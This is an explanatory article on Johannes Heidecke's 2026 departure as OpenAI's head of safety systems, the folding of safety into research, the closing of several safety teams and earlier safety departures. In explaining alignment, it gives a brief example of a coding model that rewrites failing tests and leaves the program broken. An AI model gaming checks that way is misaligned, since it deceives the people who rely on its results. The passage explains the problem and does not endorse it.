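# Johannes Heidecke's exit and the run of safety departures at OpenAI

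## What happened at OpenAI in July 2026?

OpenAI is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in 2015, that makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. At the time, the company was placing its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also holds a research post. OpenAI had already lost several leaders of safety teams since May 2024 and had closed some of the teams. Heidecke's resignation reopened arguments about whether OpenAI has particular difficulty keeping the people it puts in charge of safety, and whether a safety team can judge a model freely when it answers to the executives who are building that model.

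### OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In comments to Business Insider on Heidecke's exit, OpenAI called safety the core of that mission because safety means reducing AI's harms while releasing its benefits. *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), published by the Chinese finance site 金融界, includes those comments in a summary of the Business Insider article.

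The word "safety" covers several jobs at an AI developer. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable model can still be misaligned. For example, a coding model asked to repair a program that fails its tests might rewrite the tests and leave the program broken. Alignment researchers try to prevent this mainly through training. Other safety staff work closer to a product's launch. They test the finished model for dangerous abilities, build the filters and monitoring around it, and advise on what has to change before customers get it.

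Safety Systems is the OpenAI group that assesses and reduces the risks of models before and after release. It was created in a 2023 reorganization. Dave Willner, the head of trust and safety, stepped down in July of that year, and The Information reported that OpenAI had given up looking for a successor. The company replaced his division with three teams. According to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), Safety Systems took on the safe deployment of advanced models and AGI, Superalignment was to work on aligning systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness was to assess the safety of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that underlie the company's products.

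Those boundaries did not last long. By 2026 Superalignment no longer existed, and Heidecke's work covered all three of the original fields. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* lists that work as model alignment, rule-based reward systems and preparedness evaluations.

Rule-based rewards are a training method in which developers list features that a good reply should or should not have. A refusal, for instance, should be polite and should not lecture. A second language model checks replies against the list, and its grades become part of the score that the model in training learns to maximise. The developers can then change the rules without collecting new human ratings each time. Preparedness evaluations test whether a model could do severe damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Accounts differ on what happened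 to OpenAI's Preparedness team that July. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded it, and OpenAI answered that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

金融界, citing Business Insider, briefly describes Heidecke's team as assessing and reducing risks before OpenAI released a model. Such teams sometimes have to bring bad news to colleagues who want to launch. Much then depends on the team's reporting line, the chain of managers who oversee it and set its budget, staffing and promotions.

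### Weng, Heidecke, Jain

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and became head of safety systems three years later. He succeeded Lilian Weng, who left and co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) attributes this history to Wired. Weng left in November 2024 after nearly seven years at the company, according to her LinkedIn profile, which Business Insider consulted. By April 2025 Heidecke was appearing in public as head of safety systems, the title he is given as a conference contributor on a Singapore government website (Singapore Conference on AI, *Johannes Heidecke*, 2025).

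If Heidecke took over when Weng left, he had held the post for about twenty months when he announced his exit. The Next Web's figure of "two years" would then be rounded up.

Business Insider's list of departed safety leaders gives Weng's last title at OpenAI as vice president of research and safety, a title that comes up again in July 2026. It also says that she had earlier led the Safety Systems team. So OpenAI already had one executive in 2024 whose title joined the two fields. The title alone doesn't show whether Weng's authority over research was as wide as Glaese's is now.

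Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, replaced Heidecke as interim head while the company looked for a permanent one.

### The memo and the resignation

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff about the July change in a memo. Wired saw the memo and published its story on Friday 10 July. According to PYMNTS, whose account closely follows Wired's, Chen wrote that the safety teams would now report to Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and now took on the larger job of vice president of research and safety. Jain would report to her. Heidecke told staff in the same week that he was leaving.

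The order of events bears on whether the reorganisation prompted Heidecke's resignation or the reverse. Wired put the reorganisation first, as did Bloomberg's brief item on the Wired story, *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired* (Wong). OpenAI was slightly more exact, telling Business Insider that Heidecke decided to leave while the company was tying safety work more closely to research. He may therefore have known of the change for some time before the memo went out.

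Chen gave two slightly different justifications. In the memo, he said OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", which had shortened release cycles and created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". This is a managerial argument, because two separate groups have less time to share findings when launches are closer together, and one executive over both can settle questions sooner.

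In a statement to Wired he argued from influence. There he thanked Heidecke, and said that safety work should be part of building the most advanced models, with "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A company could want the first of these without the second. Faster coordination might mean that safety staff shape a model from the start. It might also mean that they hold fewer launches up. (The Next Web printed the words about integration as part of Chen's note to employees. PYMNTS has them as a statement to Wired, which makes them the company's public case, and leaves the argument from speed as the one known to come from the memo.)

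An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that good safety decisions require knowing what a model can do, and that good research decisions require knowing how they affect safety. This third version is closer to a principle, and few people would dispute it. It supports close contact between the two groups but doesn't establish which should report to the other.

Most of the July coverage relies on Wired's reading of one memo. The main facts are still well supported, because OpenAI confirmed to Business Insider both Glaese's new title and the closer integration, and Chen spoke about the change on the record.

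### Whom Heidecke answered to before July

According to headlines in July, OpenAI moved safety into research. That is accurate only if Heidecke still reported to the chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before the July memo. If he already reported to Chen, safety was already under research, and the memo only added a manager between him and Chen.

In March 2025, OpenAI promoted Chen from senior vice president of research to chief research officer. Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces Leadership Update* quotes the company as saying he would keep pushing the frontier "in capability and safety". The new role gave him some responsibility for safety but did not make him Heidecke's manager. In August 2025, as Altman was handing the consumer business to Fidji Simo, The Verge listed five people it expected to keep reporting directly to Altman, according to a copy of the article at techyes: Heidecke, as head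 of safety; Chen; president Greg Brockman; chief scientist Jakub Pachocki; and Peter Welinder, who ran consumer hardware. A summary from the same month, brainai-pro's *OpenAI leadership reshuffle* (2025), gives the same five names.

In late March 2026 The Information reported that Altman had told staff he was giving up direct oversight of the safety and security teams to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres. This implies that he had been overseeing the teams directly, as expected.

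Heidecke had stopped reporting to Altman more than three months before the July memo. Who took over from Altman is less well documented. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* cites The Information as reporting that safety went to Chen and security to Brockman. Intelligibberish is a weak source. The article seems to mistake Chen, the chief research officer, for a chief risk officer, since it remarks that a "CRO" traditionally manages downside exposure. But its claim about the reporting line is specific and comes from a named outlet. It also fits what happened in July, when Chen thanked Heidecke on the company's behalf and announced the new structure for the safety teams, which an executive would not usually do for teams that report to someone else.

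Safety probably moved under research in March 2026 and gained a layer of management in July. In August 2025 the head of safety systems reported directly to the chief executive. From late March 2026 he reported to Chen, who reported to Altman. Since July, Jain has reported to Glaese, Glaese to Chen, and Chen to Altman. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a commentary in the newsletter aidatumpoint, is the source for Glaese reporting to Chen, which is consistent with Chen's position as head of research.

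The July change was smaller than the headlines suggested, but the change over the whole year was larger. In March, safety lost its direct line to Altman, the one person who outranks both the research chief and the heads of the product business. That move drew much less notice, perhaps because Altman announced it together with a new model and the end of the Sora video app. The July change affected the day-to-day management of Safety Systems. Its head now has to persuade Glaese on hiring and budgets before going to Chen. However, Glaese came to the job as head of alignment, which is a branch of safety. The Next Web notes that critics believe a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay a product.

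Intelligibberish reports that safety moved to Chen in March. If safety went to someone else then, it came under research in July, but nothing else in the reporting suggests this.

### What is known of his reasons

Little is publicly known about why Heidecke left. The news became public on Friday 10 July, and he had made no public statement when Business Insider wrote about it on Monday 13 July. OpenAI says he decided to leave during the integration, but that doesn't explain why. He may have objected to the merger, or disliked reporting to Glaese after having reported to Chen and, the year before, to Altman. He may also have planned to leave anyway and chosen a time when the company was reorganizing. The published facts fit each of these explanations about equally well.

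Neither The Next Web nor Gizmodo named a next employer for Heidecke. Only aidatumpoint gave a last day for him, the end of July, and it cited no source. The date is plausible because by mid-August both Fortune (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) counted him among those who had left.

An anonymous source told Axios that people saw the summer's departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leadership ahead of OpenAI's expected stock market listing. This is the nearest thing to an insider's explanation for the exits, but it is unclear how far it applies to Heidecke. The comment follows a list of departures that names the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser, the former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, and Simo, who had gone on leave for her health and then stepped down in July. The list also mentions the head of safety, the head of ethics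 and the chief futurist, so the source may have meant all of them or only the three business executives. The article later returns to the safety teams but reports no one's view of Heidecke's own performance. It also reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams at OpenAI, left in July.

Heidecke was one of several senior people to leave OpenAI in 2026. Fortune lists three executives who announced their departures in April, including Bill Peebles of Sora and Kevin Weil of OpenAI for Science, followed by Barret Zoph, the head of enterprise sales, in June and Simo in early July. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and a former safety team leader, resigned days before the news about Heidecke. With so many others leaving, Heidecke's resignation is weak evidence of a dispute over safety in particular.

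### How the press told it

Wired reported that Heidecke's exit followed a reorganisation, and most outlets repeated that. Business Insider put him last in a list of eight departed leaders and wrote that OpenAI had been unable to keep senior safety staff. It also quoted the AI commentator Andrew Curran, who compared the turnover to a curse from *Harry Potter*.

The Next Web went furthest in presenting July as a repetition, but several of its details need correcting. The line below its headline says the reorganisation followed Heidecke's exit. Wired, OpenAI and the article's first sentence all say the reorganisation came first. The article also calls Glaese's post "a newly created role". The job's scope may be new, but Weng had the same title in 2024. Finally, the article describes OpenAI as merging its safety and research teams "under a single leader", which suggests that Glaese now runs research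 at the company, although Chen holds that role.

The Next Web's largest claim is that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead for the "second time in less than two years". The article does not identify the first time. The obvious candidate, the end of Superalignment, falls outside that period because it happened in May 2024, twenty-six months before the July memo. It also concerned only one team, whose remaining members OpenAI moved to other research teams, while Safety Systems carried on under Weng. Weng's joint title would fall within the two years if she received it in the second half of 2024, but a title is weak evidence of a merger. The March 2026 handover from Altman to Chen, which the article does not mention, fits the description and would make the count correct. Even then, the March and July changes were stages of one move, four months apart,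 and "again" is misleading for the second.

Engadget wrongly reported, in the summary line of Jackson Chen's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026), that an executive over both research and safety was replacing Heidecke's role. The role still exists, and Jain fills it. In August, Axios grouped several exits together and placed the head of safety's departure in the same week as Lightcap's, though Heidecke had announced his a month earlier.

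Gizmodo was the most flippant of the outlets. It compared safety leadership at OpenAI to the drummer's seat in Spinal Tap, the film-comedy band that keeps losing its drummers, and joked that a head of safety there is "pretty much always leaving". It was also the most careful in explaining the departures. It offered the generous reading that a young industry is still finding out where in the process its safety checks belong, and conceded that there was no direct evidence that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to ship products faster. Gizmodo admits that its joke depends on a loose idea of who counts as a head of safety. Its timeline includes the leaders of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and the mental health research, but omits Weng, the only person on any outlet's list who had held Heidecke's actual job. That job changed hands twice, from Weng to Heidecke in 2024 and from Heidecke to Jain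 in 2026.

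## Which safety teams has OpenAI dissolved, and where did their work go?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI closed three teams that the press counts as safety teams: Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. Nobody disputes those closures, but OpenAI denies having disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness. The teams did different jobs, some of which continued under new managers, while others have no known owner.

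### The 2023 split

OpenAI replaced Dave Willner's trust and safety division with the Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness teams. Willner had run the division for a year and a half when he moved to an advisory role. The Decoder quoted him explaining that he had to choose between a very intense job and his young children.

OpenAI split the division only in a loose sense. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, the Superalignment team drew its staff from the company's existing alignment team and from other groups of researchers. In October 2023, OpenAI announced Preparedness as a new team with vacancies to fill. Of the three teams, probably only Safety Systems took over much of the work of Willner's staff.

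Aleksander Madry, the MIT professor OpenAI chose to lead Preparedness, explained the division of labour in a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*. Safety Systems focused on bad people exploiting OpenAI's own systems, and Superalignment on bad AIs harming people. Preparedness covered bad people doing bad things with AI in general, and was to track how this threat changed and work out how to contain it.

By this description, the work of Safety Systems and Preparedness overlaps. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a biological weapon is misusing an OpenAI product and also poses a catastrophic risk. So when OpenAI said in 2026 that the head of safety oversaw the preparedness work, that work was at least with the most closely related team.

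### Superalignment

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how to make superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, follow human intent. It thought such systems might arrive within the decade. Developers at the time relied heavily on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's replies and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This works only while people can recognise a good reply, so OpenAI expected it to fail for superintelligence.

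The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at enormous scale on the harder problem. This would help only if the automated researcher was itself aligned, so the team meant to use AI systems to help grade work that people could not grade alone, and to study how models behave on tasks nobody has supervised. It also planned to automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in a model's internal workings. Finally, it would test its methods by deliberately training some misaligned models and checking whether the methods caught them.

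Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's cofounder and chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, a small-scale version of people supervising a superintelligence. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that about 25 people remained when OpenAI closed the team, ten months after it started. One of Kahn's sources said that a shortage of compute, the processing power needed to train and run models, had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

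### The promise of 20%

The team was supposed to have plenty of compute. In its announcement, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". This pledge was vaguer than most retellings suggest, and possibly much smaller.

In a document for the UK AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by June 2023. Chips it acquired later did not count, so if its total compute grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total. The Next Web left out the June 2023 cutoff in July 2026 when it described the pledge as "20% of the company's compute".

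The team also never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth, according to one of Kahn's sources. OpenAI had plainly broken its promise by May 2024 if it meant 20% every year, but little of the compute was due by then if it meant to deliver most of it in the fourth year.

OpenAI promised the compute for the problem of aligning superintelligence, not strictly for the Superalignment team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem and expected many other teams to contribute. To defend itself on these grounds, OpenAI would need to show how much compute the other teams used, and it did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

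Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed each quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for "flex" compute for new projects, but the sources said managers routinely turned Superalignment down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

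All of these sources were anonymous, though Leike complained publicly about compute when he resigned. The refusals seem to be stronger evidence than the missing percentage, because OpenAI could have granted some of the extra requests even if it planned to deliver the pledged compute later. It closed the team with more than three years of the pledge left.

Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Five of them said the team's access to chips got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members voted to fire Sam Altman and staff forced his return. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the team had trouble getting chips from the start. If so, the board fight matters less, and OpenAI was simply giving its chips to other work.

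### Into wider research

OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in May 2024, the same week the team's two leaders left, and told the remaining staff that it was reassigning them. The company said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. Mark Chen gave nearly the same reason for the July 2026 merger.

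In a public reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were more specific about their approach, saying they wanted a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn read the post as a shift from theoretical work on making future models safe towards testing models in development. That shift changed the work itself as well as how the teams were organised, because the founders of Superalignment had set it up thinking that methods that work on today's models would stop working on much stronger ones.

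John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment but left about three months later, in August, for the rival developer Anthropic. Fortune (2024) quoted him as wanting to deepen his focus on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. Fortune (2024) also reported that around half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by that August, so OpenAI had fewer safety staff to reassign.

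OpenAI ended a separate alignment programme in 2024 that had its own leaders and a public commitment of compute. Alignment research continued at the company, and by 2026 Mia Glaese was its head. The programme's replacement has not been stable either. In August 2026 Axios cited a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were undergoing a messy reorganisation.

### AGI Readiness

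The AGI Readiness team did policy work. It advised OpenAI on whether the company could handle AI that equals or surpasses human intellect, and on whether the world was ready to manage it, according to NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns*. A team like this needs little compute, but it does need access to decision-makers. Its leader, Brundage, had that access. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, he described his job as advising OpenAI's executives and board.

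Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 and announced the end of the team at the same time. heise online's *OpenAI dissolves AGI consulting team* noted that OpenAI gave no reason for it. For the other teams, the company at least spoke of integration or routine change.

The best record of what happened to the AGI Readiness staff is Brundage's farewell message to colleagues, which The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack publication on AI and capitalism, printed in full. The message doesn't include the team's headcount or founding date. The economic research group, which was part of AGI Readiness until recently, went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The other members were to join various teams. Brundage was also working with Joshua Achiam to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a team Achiam was then building.

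So economic research kept a clear owner. Brundage did not say which projects went to Achiam, and he named nobody to take over his job of advising executives and directors on how ready the company was. Others may have given such advice after he left, but no team still had that as its stated purpose.

### Mission Alignment

Altman had announced the Mission Alignment team a month earlier, on 25 September 2024, with Achiam in charge. Murati, McGrew and another research leader, Barret Zoph, said the same day that they were leaving. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* described the team's purpose as promoting OpenAI's stated mission. The team had seven employees when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, after about 16 months. Achiam became "chief futurist".

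An OpenAI spokesperson said that the staff had moved to different roles with similar work, and the company attributed the change to the normal reorganisations of a fast-moving business, according to Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist*. This is believable for a team of seven, but impossible to check because OpenAI did not disclose the new assignments. It was unclear whether Achiam, who was to work with OpenAI physicist Jason Pruet, would lead a new team. He resigned in July 2026.

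Mission Alignment's mandate had little in common with Superalignment's, although The Next Web called the team "Superalignment's successor". Superalignment was a technical research group of 25 or more people that ran experiments on models, and OpenAI had publicly promised it compute. Mission Alignment promoted the company's purpose. Achiam's public appearances fit that description. In October 2025, for example, he joined Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, at an event where OpenAI explained its corporate restructuring to members of its online forum.

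The confusion between the two teams probably comes from the word "alignment" in both names. In "Superalignment" it refers to whether an AI system pursues what people intend, while in "Mission Alignment" it refers to whether OpenAI pursues its stated mission. The Mission Alignment team also started four months after the Superalignment team ended, and by then the Superalignment staff who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other research teams.

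AGI Readiness is the only team that Mission Alignment could be said to have replaced, and at most in part. Brundage wrote in his message that projects moved from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment. Both teams dealt more with the company's conduct than with the behaviour of any one model.

Calcalist's August 2026 article *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* also mistakes how the teams were related, calling AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment "predecessors" of the Preparedness team. Preparedness was almost a year old when Altman announced Mission Alignment, and a year old when AGI Readiness closed. OpenAI closed several different teams, though such accounts make it look as if it kept founding and closing the same one. A replacement for one team would not have covered the work of the others.

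### Preparedness and its leaders

Preparedness has the longest history of the four and the most changes at the top. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* introduced it in October 2023, under Madry, with the task of evaluating the most advanced models and attacking them internally to find their weaknesses. It was to cover four kinds of catastrophic risk:

- persuasion tailored to individuals
- cybersecurity
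- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model copies itself and keeps going without human help

The team also had to write and maintain the company's policy on these risks, which OpenAI published that December as the Preparedness Framework. The team did not have final authority over its findings. It reported regularly to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that advises management and the board, according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*.

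In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning without announcing it. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the Preparedness team, and Tejal Patwardhan ran it day to day. The Information reported this, according to Obsolete, the same Substack newsletter under its shorter name. *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a notice from the team's launch, lists a "Tejal" among the early members, so the team seems to have kept at least one experienced member. A former senior employee still found the change alarming, and told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

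Candela left the post in the spring of 2025, again without an announcement. He disclosed it on LinkedIn about three weeks later, describing himself as an "intern" on a team that worked on healthcare uses of AI. OpenAI then told Obsolete that it had restructured its safety organisation. The Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, now handled all governance, and the chair would rotate on one-year terms. Several teams working on capabilities, evaluations and safeguards now shared the preparedness work.

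"Governance" here means the judgements that follow a test. A spokesperson said Agarwal was heading all of that work, including decisions on which safeguards a model needed. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from the same month, describes how the Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The group already existed in 2023, when The Decoder described it, but OpenAI now presented preparedness as the work of several teams under a committee instead of one team under one head.

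OpenAI partly reversed this in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as head of preparedness, again putting one person in charge of the whole subject. He still held the post in July, when Jackson Chen reported on Heidecke's departure for Engadget, but no longer held it a few weeks later.

### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported in mid-August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company described this as streamlining ahead of its stock market listing. At the time, Altman was telling employees to cut back on "side quests".

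On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson told Engadget, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (*OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*, 2026). The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Saachi Jain. Engadget said it understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head of the team, and it apologised for its original story.

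The Next Web handled the denial differently. It put the statement at the top of *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) and left the rest of the article unchanged. It pointed out that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report and that the division of the work by subject was not in dispute.

The two sides therefore agree that Scandinaro no longer runs preparedness, that different senior people are responsible for different dangers, and that the work continues. Scandinaro remains at OpenAI and now studies the implications of AI that improves itself. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, so Engadget's phrase "staff cuts" looks like a mistake. The two sides disagree on whether the people doing this work still form a team, and on whether anything besides the head changed in July.

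OpenAI's statement to Obsolete in April 2025 gives some support to its version. If preparedness work was already spread over several teams then, the arrangement the Financial Times described may have been more than a year old. Staff could reasonably have seen the loss of the one person who coordinated it as the end of the team, while the company saw only a change of manager.

Brockman's comments, however, suggest a larger change than the removal of one manager. According to Calcalist, he said that the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". He may have been talking about the wider reorganisation that began with Glaese's promotion, in which case the remark is weak evidence about Preparedness.

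Much of the dispute is over the word "team", which the public evidence can't settle. But until July, one senior person worked full-time on catastrophic risk. Since then, the most senior person known to cover all of it has been Jain, who also runs the rest of Safety Systems. TNW wrote that no single team now "holds the whole picture", which is too strong if the leads all report to her. It also wrote that decisions now sit inside "the teams shipping the product", which fits badly with that reporting line. But OpenAI named Jain as the responsible executive only after reporters asked, and a month earlier she had been only the interim head. The spokesperson called her "our head of safety" without saying whether the job was now permanent.

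### Which tasks still have an owner

The table gives the last known owner of each task, as of August 2026 unless it shows another date.

| Task | Team that held it | Last known owner |
|---|---|---|
| Aligning future, more capable models | Superalignment | Glaese, as vice president of research and safety |
| Testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers | Preparedness | Unnamed leads under Jain |
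| Testing for AI self-improvement | Preparedness | Unnamed lead under Jain; Scandinaro studies the implications |
| Persuasion, radiological and nuclear risks | Preparedness | Nobody named |
| Maintaining the Preparedness Framework | Preparedness | Probably the Safety Advisory Group, from 2025 |
| Economic research | AGI Readiness | Chatterji, from October 2024 |
| Advising executives and the board on readiness for AGI | AGI Readiness | Nobody named |
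| Promoting the mission inside and outside the company | Mission Alignment | Nobody named |

Someone has usually remained responsible for the dissolved teams' technical work on models, but not for their advice about the company. A business might understandably let that advice lapse, since launching a model requires some test results but not a view on whether the company is ready for AGI.

About 70% of the entrants to a competition that Preparedness ran at its launch emphasised persuasion as a threat, but OpenAI's statement of August 2026 does not mention it. A spokesperson's sentence may leave risks out, however, and OpenAI had revised the framework in April 2025, so the list of risks may have narrowed long before Scandinaro lost his post. The statement also omits autonomous replication, unless OpenAI now counts it under self-improvement.

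Less is publicly known about the Safety Advisory Group than about any other owner in the table. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026, but under the one-year terms the company described, her time as chair should have ended some months earlier, so her exit may not have left the chair empty. The April 2025 framework did not list the group's members, and OpenAI has not publicly named a successor to Agarwal.

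## Which safety leaders left before Heidecke, and what reasons did they give?

The first large group to leave OpenAI over safety left around the end of 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Staffers Responsible for Safety Are Jumping Ship*, disagreement about safety led Dario and Daniela Amodei to start Anthropic in 2021 with nine other former OpenAI employees. Gizmodo gives this cause in one sentence and quotes none of the eleven. Anthropic gave safety researchers who later left OpenAI another large developer to work for, and Jan Leike, John Schulman and Andrea Vallone all eventually went there.

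The next departures followed the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Of about 770 employees, 738 signed a letter asking for his return. Gizmodo searched the fullest public copy, which has 702 names, for people who had since left. It did not find Leike, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe, or the Superalignment researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and William Saunders. They may have signed a later version, but their absence from this one suggests that some of them had doubts about Altman months before they left.

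### Leike, Kokotajlo and Campbell

Leike explained his resignation on X in mid-May 2024, a couple of days after his co-leader Ilya Sutskever announced his own. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) quote him as saying he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time, "until we reached a breaking point". Over the past years, he wrote, "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to 金融界, he also said that OpenAI had to put more resources into preparing for stronger models and that building machines smarter than people is inherently dangerous.

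Leike did not name a product or a skipped test in his "shiny products" sentence, but anonymous sources have described two specific problems. Managers reportedly refused his team compute. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) also cites people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI gave its staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launch. OpenAI released that model in the week Leike resigned. Nine days might be enough for a model that differs little from one already tested, but the two accounts make his complaint about processes somewhat more specific.

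When he left, Leike asked his colleagues to change the company's culture and wrote, "I am counting on you." He did not urge them to leave too. He then joined Anthropic and continued his alignment research there, so he seems to have objected to OpenAI's choices, not to doing safety work inside a company that builds powerful models.

Kokotajlo's criticism went further than Leike's. He joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on governance, and quit in April 2024, a month before Leike. In a statement to Vox that The Decoder quotes, he said he had hoped OpenAI would behave more responsibly as it neared AGI, and that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". More compute and testing time would have met much of Leike's complaint but not Kokotajlo's, because he doubted the people who would decide how to use them. That August he told Fortune (2024) that nobody had coordinated the year's exits and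 that he thought it was "just people sort of individually giving up".

Rosie Campbell told colleagues in a Slack message in late 2024 that she was leaving OpenAI, after Miles Brundage had left and the company had dissolved the AGI Readiness team. She had joined in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies for OpenAI's API, which lets other developers use its models. She then moved to policy research, where she worked closely with Brundage on subjects such as tests for dangerous capabilities and the possibility of digital sentience.

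Campbell thanked the company for supporting "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, and said it broke her heart a little that she could no longer see a place for herself to do that work there. She was unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of many people who had shaped the culture. She reminded her colleagues that the mission was not simply to build AGI, and that the current approach to safety might not be enough for the far more powerful systems that could arrive this decade. She planned to take a break and did not name a next employer.

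Campbell wrote that she could now pursue the mission more effectively from outside, and Brundage made the same argument. But she is the only one of these departing leaders who cited the closure of a team as a reason. OpenAI had not laid off the AGI Readiness staff, so her case shows how a company can lose people it meant to keep when it reorganises.

### The price of criticism

In early 2024, OpenAI employees who left and criticised the company could lose a lot of money. In the week Leike resigned, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions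 of dollars, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage on his blog.

According to HITB's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024), which carries an Ars Technica report, employees had been under pressure to sign since at least 2019 and had a week to do it.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. He told Vox that the equity he gave up would have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. His account is more credible than most because he gave up that much to be able to speak. It may still be incomplete, because the confidentiality terms he accepted when OpenAI hired him still applied after he left.

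OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed. According to The Decoder, it said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who declined to sign. That is a limited defence, because the threat of losing shares can keep people quiet even if the company never carries it out.

Altman apologised on X that Saturday, calling the policy one of the few things in his time running OpenAI that had left him "genuinely embarrassed" (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024)). He wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Vox then published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. Altman's signature is on one of them, dated 10 April 2023. Business Insider describes it as part of the incorporation papers of the holding company that handles OpenAI's equity, and quotes Piper as saying several passages gave the company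 almost arbitrary power over that equity.

Altman's signature shows that he approved documents containing this power. His denial could still be true, because a chief executive can sign incorporation papers without knowing how the staff who process departures will use them. But according to Gizmodo, other senior executives had also signed such documents, and Vox found a pattern of high-pressure tactics in hundreds of leaked pages. It is unlikely that the leadership as a whole was unaware of these tactics.

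OpenAI changed the policy on 23 May 2024. It wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to a statement reprinted by Quartz. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI also would not enforce non-solicitation terms, which usually stop departing employees from recruiting former colleagues.

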